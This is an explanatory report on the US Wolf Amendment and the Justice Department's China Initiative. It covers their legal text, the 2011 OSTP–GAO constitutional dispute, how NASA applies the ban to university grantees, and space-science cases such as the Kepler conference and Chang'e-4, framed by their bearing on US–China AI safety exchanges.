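# The Wolf Amendment and the China Initiative: legal barriers to US–China scientific contact and what they imply for AI safety exchanges

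## What the two measures are and where they came from

The Wolf Amendment is a clause that Congress has included in the annual laws funding part of the US government since April 2011. It bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from spending money on bilateral work with China unless an official exception applies. The China Initiative was a programme that the US Department of Justice began and ended on its own authority. From November 2018 to February 2022, it steered federal prosecutors towards economic espionage and related offences with a link to China, and some of the people they charged were university scientists.

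Neither measure was designed with AI in mind, but both now affect *AI safety exchanges* between Americans and Chinese, which include meetings, joint studies and transfers of information about preventing harm from AI systems. Anyone planning such an exchange has to consider the rules and habits of caution that the two measures introduced.

### The agreement of 1979

Official scientific contact between the two countries rests on the US–China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement, which is much older than either measure. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it on 31 January 1979, weeks after their governments established diplomatic relations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), it was the first major agreement between the two governments, and the United States wanted it as part of a strategy to counter the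 Soviet Union. It is an umbrella agreement that does not require anyone to carry out a particular project. An estimated 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements fall under it, in fields from agriculture to nuclear safety, and these can settle who pays for a project and who owns the results.

The agreement leaves all activities subject to each country's own laws, so it does not protect them from a domestic ban. It also makes OSTP the American executive agent, opposite China's Ministry of Science and Technology. OSTP was running the American side of the agreement when Congress barred it from bilateral work in 2011.

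By then the bargain looked different than it had in 1979. China rose from seventh in research spending in 1991 to second in 2021 among the countries that report such figures to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Critics of the agreement cite a 2017 finding by American patent officials that projects under it had produced more than 400 Chinese patents, which China had commercialised with no commercial benefit to the United States. Its defenders answer, according to the Congressional Research Service, that it gives American researchers access to large pools of research subjects and long-running health studies, and that a scientifically stronger China is a more useful partner. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a specialist commentary, combines elements of both positions, granting that China has probably gained more over the years but arguing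 that the United States now stands to gain from staying in.

The doubts still nearly ended the agreement. When its term ran out in August 2023, the two governments extended it six months at a time until it lapsed on 27 August 2024. On 13 December 2024 they signed a protocol that amended it and renewed it for five years. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024), the renewal took effect from the date of the lapse, so the agreement runs to August 2029. The renewed agreement is much narrower. McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, reported that it covers only basic research and excludes the development of critical and emerging technologies. In a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), an American official gave data from earthquake sensors as an example of what remained.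 Some Republicans in Congress still objected, arguing that the decision belonged to the incoming president, Donald Trump.

### Satellites, spies and Frank Wolf

The Wolf Amendment grew out of a dispute over American help with Chinese rockets. In 1999 a House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, published the declassified version of its report on China's acquisition of American military and space technology. The Cox Report dealt partly with Hughes and Loral, two American satellite makers whose satellites were launched on Chinese rockets in the 1990s. Some of the launches failed, and engineers from the companies helped investigate why. The committee concluded that their advice had helped China make its rockets more reliable and might have benefited its missiles. Many in Congress concluded from the episode that civil and commercial contact can transfer military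 know-how even when no weapons change hands.

Dana Rohrabacher was still applying that lesson twelve years later, when he chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing *Efforts to Transfer America's Leading Edge Science to China* (2011). He asked how NASA and OSTP could cooperate with China without repeating the Hughes and Loral affair, and he traced China's progress in missiles and rockets directly to the transfers of the 1990s. His account is sweeping, since he gave no estimate of what China's engineers would have achieved on their own, but it explains why he could see a scientific meeting as a security breach.

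Frank Wolf, a Republican from Virginia, shared the view and was better placed to act on it. In 2011 he chaired the House Appropriations Subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, which drafts the yearly budgets of agencies including NASA, OSTP and the Justice Department. A chairman in that position can write an *appropriations rider*, a policy condition attached to a spending law, instead of having to win a vote on a separate China law. The rider lapses unless Congress renews it, but members who dislike it must vote against the whole budget to stop it. Wolf put his into a 175-page bill that funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year, as Physics Today reported in *Holdren at odds with lawmaker over science policy contacts with China* (2011). The magazine could not explain why he had restricted NASA and OSTP but not the National Science Foundation and the Commerce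 Department, which were also under his subcommittee's jurisdiction.

Wolf's own account suggests why the rider applied to NASA and OSTP. He told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that in the autumn of 2010 he had learned from the press that Charles Bolden, the head of NASA, was about to spend a week in China discussing cooperation in space. He then found that John Holdren, the director of OSTP, had spent 21 days there on three trips in a single year. Wolf complained that Congress had heard very little about either man's travel.

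Wolf objected to the trips on both security and human rights grounds, and he did not separate the two. In remarks to a congressional advisory commission, published as *Wolf Statement at U.S.-China Commission Hearing* (2011), he argued that the People's Liberation Army led China's space programme, so any partnership with the programme was a partnership with the army. He said that China spied on American agencies more aggressively than any other country did, and that Chinese hackers had attacked the computers in his own office. He spoke at equal length about jailed bishops, Tibetan prisoners and the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo. While Liu was in prison, Barack Obama had given a state dinner for China's leader, Hu Jintao, and promised more cooperation in space. Wolf saw such cooperation as a reward that a government with that record had not earned.

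The mix of motives matters because they point to different remedies. A rule meant to prevent theft could in principle allow harmless projects, but if cooperation is a reward to be withheld, harmless projects are as objectionable as risky ones. In a later letter, *Wolf Letter to NASA's Bolden Correcting Record on Restrictions Involving Chinese Nationals*, Wolf said he wanted to limit new collaboration until China improved its human rights record and reduced its cyberattacks and spying, so he meant the ban partly as leverage.

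At the 2011 hearing, Russ Carnahan, the senior Democrat on the panel, countered that the United States could work with China and press it for reforms at the same time. He quoted Ronald Reagan, who in 1983 had called science and technology an essential part of the relationship. Rohrabacher replied that he had worked on those speeches himself and that Reagan's offer had depended on China's becoming freer. Holdren had already met Chinese officials in May 2011, within weeks of the rider's passage. He acted on the Justice Department's advice, according to Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* (2011).

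### From rockets to laboratories

The concern later spread from space to all of American industry and research. Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. In *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage*, Sessions (2018) led with trade secret theft and unveiled an indictment accusing a Chinese state-owned company, a Taiwanese company and three individuals of stealing memory-chip designs worth up to $8.75 billion from the American manufacturer Micron. He said the Justice Department had charged nobody with spying for China from 2013 to 2016 but had charged three people since the start of 2017, and was prosecuting five other cases of trade secret theft for the Chinese government's benefit. Sessions took this as a sign that Chinese espionage was rising fast, but the numbers are small, and charges also rise when prosecutors look harder.

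Towards the end of the speech, Sessions named research labs and universities as new targets of espionage. A Department of Justice fact sheet set out ten goals for the programme. Most of them concerned foreign investment, telecommunications supply chains, bribery by Chinese companies and unregistered lobbying, and had nothing to do with professors. One goal was to develop a strategy for what the department called "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in laboratories, universities and the defence industry whom China had drawn into transferring technology against American interests.

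Neither document mentions talent programmes or undisclosed foreign posts, which later dominated the academic cases. A *talent programme* is a Chinese government scheme that recruits scientists abroad for full-time or part-time posts in China. American law did not make it a crime to join one. Researchers and universities that take federal money do, however, have a *disclosure duty*, which means they must report foreign posts, funding and collaborations to the agency that funds them. Most university research is open, so there is seldom a secret to steal, and it is hard to prove that a professor is passing on know-how. It is far easier to prove that the professor took a Chinese salary and left it off a form, which gave officials who worried about talent programmes a practical reason to pursue failures to disclose.

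In December 2024 the University of Delaware settled civil allegations that it had failed to tell NASA about a professor's ties to China when he worked on a grant issued in 2020. The House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026) lists these ties as a job at a Chinese university, a place in a talent programme and money from China's main science foundation. The government alleged that the university's failure to disclose them had caused NASA to violate the Wolf Amendment. The case therefore involved both the Wolf Amendment and the kind of undisclosed ties that the China Initiative had pursued. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

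Officials now use the term *research security* for rules and checks of this kind, which are meant to keep foreign governments from exploiting US-funded research.

### A condition on money, a choice of cases

The measures differ mainly in legal form. The Wolf Amendment is a condition on spending. It binds NASA and OSTP directly, and NASA passes it on to universities through the terms of its grants and contracts. It restricts the joint activity itself, however open the partners are about it. An American astronomer who discloses a project with a Beijing observatory and publishes every result may still have a problem if NASA paid for the American half.

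The China Initiative created no new prohibitions. Sessions invited its members to propose legislation if they needed it, but the programme itself set priorities for agents and attorneys, and prosecutors used criminal statutes that already applied to everyone. A chemist without NASA funding, whom the Wolf Amendment did not cover, could still be charged with lying about a post in Wuhan.

The Wolf Amendment is a rider on spending laws, so its restriction would lapse if Congress left it out of one. The Justice Department dropped the China Initiative's name and priorities when it closed the program in 2022, but every statute behind the prosecutions stayed in force.

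Both measures can also affect people they do not cover. A *chilling effect* occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear investigation or punishment, and unclear rules make it worse. In *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) reported that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had asked some grantees to remove papers with foreign co-authors from their progress reports. A research-compliance specialist said that everybody was confused about how the agency now interpreted its own rule. Scientists in that position may well avoid working with foreign co-authors in the future.

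### Three tracks of dialogue

Diplomats call talks between governments *Track 1*, talks that mix officials with private experts *Track 1.5*, and talks among private experts only *Track 2*. AI safety exchanges now take place on Tracks 1 and 2. At their summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a government dialogue on the risks and benefits of what the White House calls "super intelligence", along with a channel for communicating about incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), from the Chinese state news service ECNS, reported that scholars and industry representatives had discussed AI safety governance in Track 2 meetings.

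The legal position depends on the track, because the Wolf Amendment applies to an OSTP official but not to a privately funded professor. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed new rules for federal grants that would in effect extend the amendment to every federal agency and every federally funded scientist, according to a Washington Post report cited in Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026).

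### Timeline, 1979–2026

- **January 1979.** Carter and Deng sign the science and technology agreement.
- **1999.** The Cox committee publishes its findings on satellite and missile technology.
- **April 2011.** Congress passes Wolf's rider.
- **October 2011.** The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concludes that OSTP broke the rider by meeting Chinese officials in May.
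- **November 2018.** Sessions launches the China Initiative.
- **February 2022.** The Justice Department closes it.
- **December 2024.** Washington and Beijing renew the 1979 agreement in a narrower form.
- **January 2026.** House lawmakers withdraw language that would have told the Justice Department to revive the China Initiative, as Samson (2026) reported in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*.
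- **July 2026.** The National Science Foundation moves from case-by-case approval to a full ban on work with restricted Chinese institutions and their employees, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*.
- **September 2026.** A stopgap spending law, signed on 2 September, blocks the budget office's grant rule while it funds the government until 11 December, as Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December Is Coming* explains. Later in the month Trump and Xi agree on the AI dialogue and the incident channel.
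- **November 2026.** More than 100 organisations complain to Congress that other agencies, NASA and the National Science Foundation among them, are trying to adopt similar grant terms in the meantime, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026).

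## What the Wolf Amendment forbids and how an exception is certified

The Wolf Amendment, which other agencies are now trying to copy, is fewer than 300 words long. Its latest full-year version is section 526 of the law that funds the commerce, justice and science agencies for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). The Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026) gives the full text, which the House took up on 8 January 2026. Writers usually paraphrase the section, and they disagree on whether the agency or the FBI certifies an exception, but the wording is clear on this.

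### The ban

Subsection (a) contains the main prohibition. It binds NASA and OSTP but no other agency that the same law funds. It covers only "funds made available by this Act", so it does not apply to work funded from other sources.

With that money, NASA and OSTP may not "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" any policy, programme, order or contract for bilateral work with China or a Chinese-owned company, even if the work is only coordination. Because the ban covers planning and designing, a NASA official who drafts a joint mission with China during office hours breaks the rule even if nobody in China sees the draft.

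The word "bilateral" narrows the ban. Congress left it undefined, but it must exclude something, and it excludes multilateral activity, in which participants from a third country also take part. NASA's advice to scientists relies heavily on that exclusion.

The Justice Department concluded in *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) that the clause covers only dealings that are in some sense cooperative. OSTP had asked that year whether it could keep serving on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks and sometimes negotiates conditions with a Chinese buyer. The department said it could, because although such conditions may be a kind of contract, they are regulation rather than collaboration when the United States imposes them on a buyer who wants a deal.

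Subsection (a) has its own exception for activities specifically authorised by a law enacted after the rider. Each year's rider resets the date, so earlier authorisations do not count. The 1979 science agreement does not qualify either, because it is an agreement between the two countries' executive branches, not an act of Congress.

Subsection (b) bars NASA and OSTP from using the money to host "official Chinese visitors" at facilities "belonging to or utilized by NASA". This ban is narrower than the main one in that it applies only to these facilities and only to official visitors, not to every Chinese citizen. It is wider in that it omits the word "bilateral", so on a plain reading it would still apply to a Chinese official who came to a NASA centre with a delegation from ten countries. It could also apply to a building that belongs to a contractor or a university, if NASA uses it.

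Section 532 also requires NASA, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation to report to the appropriations committees every quarter on their employees' official travel to China and its purpose. The requirement does not cover OSTP, although Wolf had complained in 2011 about trips by the heads of both NASA and OSTP.

### Who certifies, and what

Subsections (c) and (d) create the exception. A *Wolf certification* is a formal finding, sent to Congress in advance, that an activity meets two conditions. It lifts both the main ban and the ban on hosting.

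The first condition is that the activity must "pose no risk" of giving China or a Chinese-owned company any technology, data or other information that bears on national or economic security. Read strictly, this standard is nearly impossible to meet, because it allows no level of risk and two experts who talk for long enough will exchange something of economic value. An official can certify this condition most confidently when the content is fixed beforehand, as in a presentation of published results. Open-ended research is harder to certify because nobody knows in advance what the partners will learn from each other.

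The second condition is that the activity will not involve "knowing interactions" with officials whom the United States has determined to be directly involved in human rights violations. The word "knowing" protects an agency that meets such an official without realizing it. The section does not specify who makes the determination or where an agency should look it up. The two conditions match Wolf's two objections to cooperation.

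The text is clear that the agency certifies. The exception covers activities "which NASA or OSTP, after consultation with the Federal Bureau of Investigation, have certified". The agency must consult the FBI first and send it a copy of the certification afterwards, but nothing in the section requires the FBI to agree. The other account presumably arose because an agency would be foolish to certify over the FBI's objection, so in practice the FBI has something close to a veto.

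The agency must send the certification to the House and Senate appropriations committees and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity. The certification must describe the activity's purpose, agenda, major participants, place and time. These details fit an event better than a three-year research programme, which has no single agenda and whose participants change. An agency wanting to certify such a programme would have to break it into pieces or describe it very loosely.

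The committees receive notice, but the activity can go ahead without their approval. A chairman who dislikes it has a month to object and may keep objecting afterwards. John Culberson, the Republican who succeeded Wolf as chairman and shared his views on China, maintained that NASA had not complied with the law before holding a bilateral meeting, as reported in SpacePolicyOnline's *Culberson Insists NASA Did Not Comply with Law Prior to China Meeting*. Section 526 does not designate anyone to resolve such disputes.

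### The version without an exception

Section 1340, the original version of the ban, became law on 15 April 2011 and had no certification process. It banned bilateral activity in the same terms as today's clause and extended the ban to hosting official Chinese visitors. Only a later law could authorize an exception, so even a harmless half-hour meeting between Holdren and a Chinese official required an act of Congress.

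Seven months later, on 18 November 2011, the previously absolute ban gained an exception. The *Consolidated and Further Continuing Appropriations Act, 2012* (2011) kept the ban as section 539 but let the agencies release an activity themselves through certification. The notice period was 30 days by fiscal 2015 and still is. The exception was demanding, and it came too late for the one serious test of the clause, which took place under section 1340.

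### Holdren's dinner and the president's power

The test began on 6 May 2011, three weeks after section 1340 became law, when OSTP took part in the US–China Dialogue on Innovation Policy in Washington. Holdren met China's minister of science and technology, opened and closed the proceedings and sat on panels. On 8 May OSTP gave a dinner for six Chinese guests. Over the next two days Holdren spoke several times at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a larger meeting convened by the Treasury and State departments, on subjects including climate science. Armstrong (2011), in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, reported that these activities cost OSTP about $3,500, including the dinner and the time of nine employees.

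On 11 May, the day after the talks ended, Wolf wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), where Thomas Armstrong was a lawyer, to ask whether OSTP had broken the law. OSTP did not deny that the wording of the ban covered its activities, but argued that the ban was unconstitutional as applied to them. It also pointed out that one aim of the innovation talks was to persuade China to give up procurement and intellectual property policies that discriminated against foreigners, so the ban had applied to a meeting where the American side made many of the complaints.

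The constitutional argument came from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Its head, Virginia Seitz, set it out in an opinion of 19 September 2011 that confirmed earlier advice. She argued that the Constitution makes the president the country's representative to foreign governments, with the power to decide when to negotiate, about what, with what aim and through whom. In her view, Congress may regulate foreign trade or refuse foreign aid, but it cannot tell the president whom to send to a meeting.

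She then argued that it made no difference that Congress had only withheld money, because Congress may not use its control of spending to govern what it could not govern directly. Among other authorities, she cited a Supreme Court justice's remark that Congress could not impair the president's power to pardon by refusing to pay for pen and paper.

Once the talks counted as diplomacy, Holdren could go on chairing the joint commission under the 1979 agreement, and OSTP could pay for his staff's preparation, his travel, interpreters and meeting rooms. OSTP could also offer visiting delegations small gifts and meals. It could support a working group of American and Chinese experts from business and universities, as long as the group was supplying officials with information for their talks.

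Seitz accepted that Congress could still stop OSTP from doing things that were not diplomatic. In her example, OSTP and China agree on targets for energy efficiency, and OSTP then wants to join a conference at which American companies work out how to meet them. Congress may refuse to pay for that, because carrying out an agreement at home is not diplomacy. But reviewing whether the agreement has worked, to prepare for the next round of talks, is diplomacy. The Justice Department therefore treated section 1340 as valid in some applications and told OSTP to disregard it only in the others.

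The court decisions Seitz cited support, in general terms, the president's leading role in foreign affairs. But for her narrower claim, that Congress cannot use a spending condition to rule out a particular negotiator, she relied mostly on earlier opinions of her own office and on past presidents' veto messages and signing statements. Those show what the executive branch has long believed about its own powers, but they aren't rulings by a neutral party. A court might give more weight to Congress's control over federal spending than she did.

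GAO, which works for Congress, issued its own decision, B-321982, on 11 October 2011. Its general counsel, Lynn Gibson, read the statute literally. She found that section 1340 barred OSTP from spending money to coordinate bilaterally with China in any way, that OSTP had done so, and that no later law authorised it. She declined to consider whether the section was constitutional because that was a question for the courts. Until a court ruled otherwise, GAO would presume that a law passed by Congress and signed by the president was valid. She knew of no court that had examined the clause.

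Gibson also found a second violation, this one of the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal officials to spend more than Congress has made available for a purpose. When Congress prohibits a purpose altogether, the amount available is zero, so any spending exceeds it. By that reasoning, spending $3,500 was enough to break one of the main laws protecting Congress's control over spending. The Wolf Amendment contains no penalty of its own, so this finding gives it most of its legal force inside government. OSTP had to report the violation to the president and to Congress.

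The two opinions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Gibson decided that the talks fell within the ban, a point OSTP had never disputed. Seitz decided that the ban could not lawfully apply to the talks, an issue Gibson refused to take up. When Rohrabacher's subcommittee held its hearing in November, Holdren still stood by the Justice Department's memo. By then, Wolf had asked Attorney General Eric Holder to rescind the memo and hold Holdren accountable, according to SpaceNews.

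Even if OSTP had the better constitutional argument, Congress could cut its budget without Holder or a court. In July the House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill giving OSTP $3 million, less than half of the $6.6 million it had received for 2011. Physics Today quoted Wolf's subcommittee as complaining that OSTP's "disregard" for the rule showed a lack of respect for Congress.

The certification route added in November 2011 did not resolve the disagreement, because Seitz's reasoning did not depend on the earlier lack of an exception. If only the president may choose his negotiators, Congress cannot forbid one of them to go, and it also cannot make him wait 30 days and certify that there is no risk. The same dispute would arise if OSTP joined government talks on AI. The opinion offers very little to NASA's scientists, though, because a professor measuring starlight with a colleague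 in Nanjing is not conducting the president's diplomacy.

### How the rule reaches a university

Section 526 applies directly to NASA, which passes the restriction on to professors through its grants. NASA declared that it could not fund any grant involving bilateral work with China, whether by the main recipient or a subrecipient. This departure from its ordinary grant rules took effect on 25 April 2011, ten days after section 1340 became law. UC Merced's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA)* reproduces the text. The restriction also covers work under a "no-exchange of funds arrangement", in which each side pays its own way.

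NASA also had to decide who counts as Chinese, because Congress had not defined the terms. According to UC Riverside's *NASA Restrictions*, NASA's guidance of February 2012 included the People's Republic, any company it owns and any company incorporated under its laws. University of Rochester's *Guidance on NASA Prohibitions and Disclosures for University Researchers* (2024) explains that the last category includes Chinese universities, because NASA considers them incorporated under Chinese law. A physics department thus has the same legal standing as a state rocket manufacturer. The inclusion of universities, which Congress never mentioned, is probably the most consequential step in the scheme, since most of the Chinese scientists with whom an American academic might want to work have a university post.

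Whether someone may work on a NASA project depends on their affiliation, not their nationality. A Chinese citizen who studies or teaches at an American university may take part, but an American citizen with a post at a Chinese university may not, nor may a visiting student still affiliated with one. UMBC's *NASA Restrictions on Funding Activities with China* notes, however, that NASA's grant and technical officers review the participation of Chinese nationals before they make an award.

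When a university submits a proposal to NASA, its authorised representative must attest that the university complies with the ban, and the university in turn questions its own staff. The forms staff fill in often have "certification" in their titles, but they help the university assure NASA that no banned bilateral activity is taking place under the grant. A Wolf certification, by contrast, is a finding by NASA that exempts such an activity from the ban.

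For example, everyone on a project, including students and people whom NASA will not pay, must complete the form in Colorado State University's *NASA Certification* (2022) before the university will submit the proposal. The questions cover money or any other support from China, active collaborations, posts of any kind (such as honorary appointments and talent programmes), and ties to the Chinese government or military. Anyone who answers yes must explain how they will keep the connection apart from the NASA work. They must also promise to update the form at once if anything changes.

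Case Western Reserve University's *NASA Restrictions on Bilateral Activities with China* warns its researchers that, for a violation, NASA may refuse to cover costs, end the award, or refer the university for suspension or debarment, which would cut it off from federal funding beyond NASA. Prosecutors later made assurances of this kind central to the criminal case against Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee.

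Universities ask researchers to report more than the ban covers. Faculty members at George Mason University objected, in effect, that they could not tell what a "work-related relationship" with someone in China was, and asked for a list. The university's *Frequently asked questions on NASA China PI and team member certification*, revised in February 2025, says that a list is impossible and that they should take a "broad and inclusive" approach. They must report a book or article in preparation with a Chinese co-author even if it has nothing to do with NASA. They must also report a seat on the editorial board of a journal based in China, but not the refereeing of a Chinese author's manuscript. NASA had also told the university that researchers must disclose multilateral collaborations, although the ban does not cover them. A scientist can therefore get into trouble for leaving a lawful project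 off the form.

### One paper and a trip to Beijing

Suppose an astronomer in Arizona has a NASA grant and has written a paper with a colleague at a university in Nanjing. NASA's published answers for applicants, still in use in 2019, show how much collaboration she is allowed.

If the astronomer and her Nanjing colleague are the only authors, the paper is a bilateral activity. NASA's answer dealt with papers left over from before the ban, and even for those, NASA money could not cover page charges or other expenses. Universities now state the rule more directly, and Rochester tells its researchers that such papers are prohibited. The astronomer could use other money, such as a private foundation grant, to write the paper if she kept it entirely separate from her NASA project and did not bring her colleague into that project. NASA's answers also listed the National Science Foundation (NSF)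 as an acceptable source, but NSF's own ban of July 2026 now rules out its funding for work with restricted Chinese institutions.

If the paper also has a co-author from a university in Munich, its authors work in three countries, so NASA generally considers it multilateral and the grantee may use her grant. The data and findings are the same, and the colleague in Nanjing can still learn whatever he might have learned from her. The distinction makes little sense as a safeguard against leaks, though it does serve one of Wolf's purposes, which was to withhold bilateral partnership from China. A German citizen employed in Arizona would not make the paper multilateral, because NASA goes by the country of each author's institution rather than citizenship.

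The third author does not guarantee that her paper complies, however. NASA qualifies its rule with "generally" and sets no minimum for what the third author must contribute, so a name added at the last moment might satisfy the rule or might look like evasion. Some universities are stricter. Columbia University's *U.S. Agency Specific Funding Restrictions* gives co-authorship with someone at a Chinese institution as an example of bilateral activity, and makes no allowance there for authors from elsewhere. At a university with George Mason's policy, she would have to report the collaboration in any case.

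Suppose next that she drops the co-authors and wants only to use measurements from a Chinese ground station. She may use them if they are public, and she may also take Chinese data from the archive of an international body to which China belongs. She may not enter into any agreement with a Chinese organisation to get the data, and NASA specifies that an oral agreement counts. It is unclear whether registering on a website and accepting its terms of use counts too, so a cautious researcher would ask her grant officer first.

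The same principle governs data going the other way. She can post her results on a public web page, where anyone in Nanjing can download them, because publishing to the whole world is not a bilateral activity. But Case Western Reserve tells its researchers not to send NASA-funded data directly to a Chinese university or to share them through a common computer system.

Finally, a conference in Beijing invites her to speak. NASA lets its employees, contractors and grantees attend "some" large multilateral conferences in China, such as the 2012 general assembly of the International Astronomical Union. At such a conference, she can give her talk and discuss science with Chinese colleagues, since general scientific discussion is not a policy, programme, order or contract. If the conversation turns to a joint project between NASA and a Chinese institute, she has to stop. The permission for large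 multilateral conferences would not cover a small workshop for only Americans and Chinese, whatever its subject.

NASA can approve exceptions for grantees, but only in advance. Rochester, for example, tells researchers to talk to their programme officer before they apply to China for samples of the moon rocks it brought back. Neither a professor nor a university can issue a Wolf certification, so they depend on NASA's willingness to make the "no risk" finding and to defend it before the committees that write its budget.

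### The next rider and a permanent law

House appropriators propose to keep the rider for fiscal 2027. Section 526 of their draft bill, dated 24 April (House Appropriations Committee, 2026), repeats the 2026 clause without substantive change, including the certification test, the FBI's role and the 30-day requirement. The draft also contains a similar restriction that would bar the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards, from funding research that uses high-performance computers located in China. The government is currently running on a stopgap law that lasts until 11 December 2026. Such laws ordinarily extend the previous year's conditions along with its funding, so the 2026 clause presumably still binds NASA and OSTP.

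On 10 July 2025, Representative Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, introduced the *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* (H.R. 4360) to end the yearly renewal. The bill, which went to the House science committee, copies most of the rider but has no expiry date, so only a repeal could end it. It would apply to all federal funds instead of those in a single spending act, which would prevent the use of another agency's appropriation to pay for a forbidden activity. The bill also adds the National Space Council, a White House body that coordinates space policy, and would send certifications to the House science and Senate commerce committees as well as to the appropriators.

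Webster's bill would not change the test for an exception. It would also leave the constitutional dispute unresolved, because Seitz's objection to Congress choosing the president's negotiators applies to a permanent statute as much as to a rider. The list of restricted agencies would stay short and would still omit the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. In that respect the bill is far narrower than the grant rule that the White House budget office proposed in May 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the present session ends in January 2027.

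## What the Wolf Amendment changed in space science

Webster's bill would make permanent a rule that NASA has applied unevenly. NASA officials have turned away Chinese scientists whom the law did not exclude. Meanwhile, NASA grantees have published hundreds of papers with Chinese co-authors, though the law may have barred them from using NASA money to write them. The agency has also used the official exception, mostly for small exchanges whose content it could settle in advance.

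### The Kepler conference

In November 2013, NASA's Ames Research Center was due to host a conference on Kepler, a space telescope that had found hundreds of planets around other stars. That September, Ames refused to register six Chinese postdoctoral researchers, some of whom worked at American universities. A Kepler specialist at Ames wrote in an email that federal legislation forbade NASA to host any Chinese citizen at a conference in its facilities, including those already working in the United States.

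Debra Fischer, a Yale astronomer whose postdoc Ames had turned away, threatened to withdraw her whole team, according to Physics World's *Astronomers call off boycott of NASA conference*. Geoffrey Marcy of Berkeley also refused to attend, pointing out that the meeting was about planets trillions of miles away. Members of the organising committee told NASA that they would have looked for another venue if they had known about the exclusion. China's foreign ministry called it discriminatory, according to *Shutdown slows bid to fix NASA-China controversy* (2013).

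The email misstated the law. In a letter of 8 October, printed in the Congressional Record (2013), Wolf told Bolden that the clause did not restrict individual Chinese nationals unless they were acting as official representatives of their government. A postdoc at Yale was not acting in that role. The obstacle was a temporary NASA policy that barred citizens of eight countries from certain facilities to prevent espionage, according to Physics Today's *NASA will let banned Chinese scientists reapply for conference* (2013).

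Bolden replied two days later in *Text of Bolden Response to Wolf Letter Re Chinese Participation* (2013), blaming mid-level managers at Ames who had acted without consulting headquarters and promising that the scientists could reapply. The astronomers dropped their boycott. But a government shutdown had sent home more than 95 per cent of NASA's staff, and *Wolf Disputes Effect of Law on Chinese Participation in Kepler Conference* (2013) noted that anyone who still needed a visa no longer had time to get one.

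Officials had therefore gone further than the law required, though Wolf had some part in it. He had pressed NASA over security lapses at its Ames and Langley centres, and his letter endorsed the temporary restrictions that followed. Bolden wrote that his managers had acted after "a period of significant concern and scrutiny from Congress". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wolf Shirks Responsibility for Effects of China Ban* put much of the blame on Wolf, but also noted that NASA scientists had avoided Chinese contacts before the ban. A manager at Ames had good reason to refuse when in doubt, because turning away a harmless postdoc might lead to an apology, while admitting the wrong person could anger the chairman who wrote NASA's budget.

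### A Moon landing and a crowded orbit

The law does require an exception when NASA deals directly with the China National Space Administration (CNSA). In late 2018 NASA sought one for Chang'e-4, a Chinese probe about to land on the far side of the Moon. It hoped to detect the landing's plume with an instrument on its Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, according to the NASA statement reproduced by Go Taikonauts (2019).

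The two sides exchanged little information. NASA gave China the orbiter's planned path, and China gave NASA the latitude, longitude and time of the landing, AFP (2019) reported. The orbiter was in the wrong place to observe Chang'e-4's landing on 3 January 2019, but NASA still planned to photograph the site later that month. The two agencies agreed to present any significant findings to a United Nations committee in Vienna. The exchange was easy for NASA to certify as posing no risk, because both sides knew beforehand what they would share and the American data were public.

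Thomas Zurbuchen, then NASA's head of science, wrote on Twitter that the agency had "the required approval from Congress". Congress only has to receive notice, so describing the exception this way makes it sound harder to obtain than it is.

NASA and China seem to have discussed more than a single observation. According to Wu Yanhua, a senior official in China's lunar programme, the Americans asked China to keep its relay satellite working for longer so that a future American lander on the far side of the Moon could use it. He said they also discussed putting a beacon on Chang'e-4 to guide later landings. AFP's *NASA and China collaborate on Moon exploration* (2019) reported his account and quoted Henry Hertzfeld, director of the Space Policy Institute at George Washington University, who warned that ambitious projects would face "a much higher barrier". A joint lunar base, for example, might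 require the partners to share technology, and NASA would struggle to certify that as free of risk.

NASA had a more urgent reason to talk to China in 2021. China's Tianwen-1 spacecraft entered orbit around Mars on 10 February. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which predicts close approaches between spacecraft there, had orbital data from European and Indian missions but none from China. China published little about Tianwen-1's orbit, and the spacecraft kept manoeuvring in its first weeks. People familiar with JPL's Mars work told SpaceNews that the lack of data had become frustrating.

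NASA certified an exchange of orbital data. CNSA confirmed that the two agencies held working-level meetings from January to March, according to Click2Houston's *US, China consulted on safety as their crafts headed to Mars* (2021). By 23 June, a collision check published by NASA JPL (2021) included Tianwen-1 among eight active spacecraft, using a predicted orbit for Tianwen-1 that covered three weeks. The check found no encounter close enough to trigger its highest alert.

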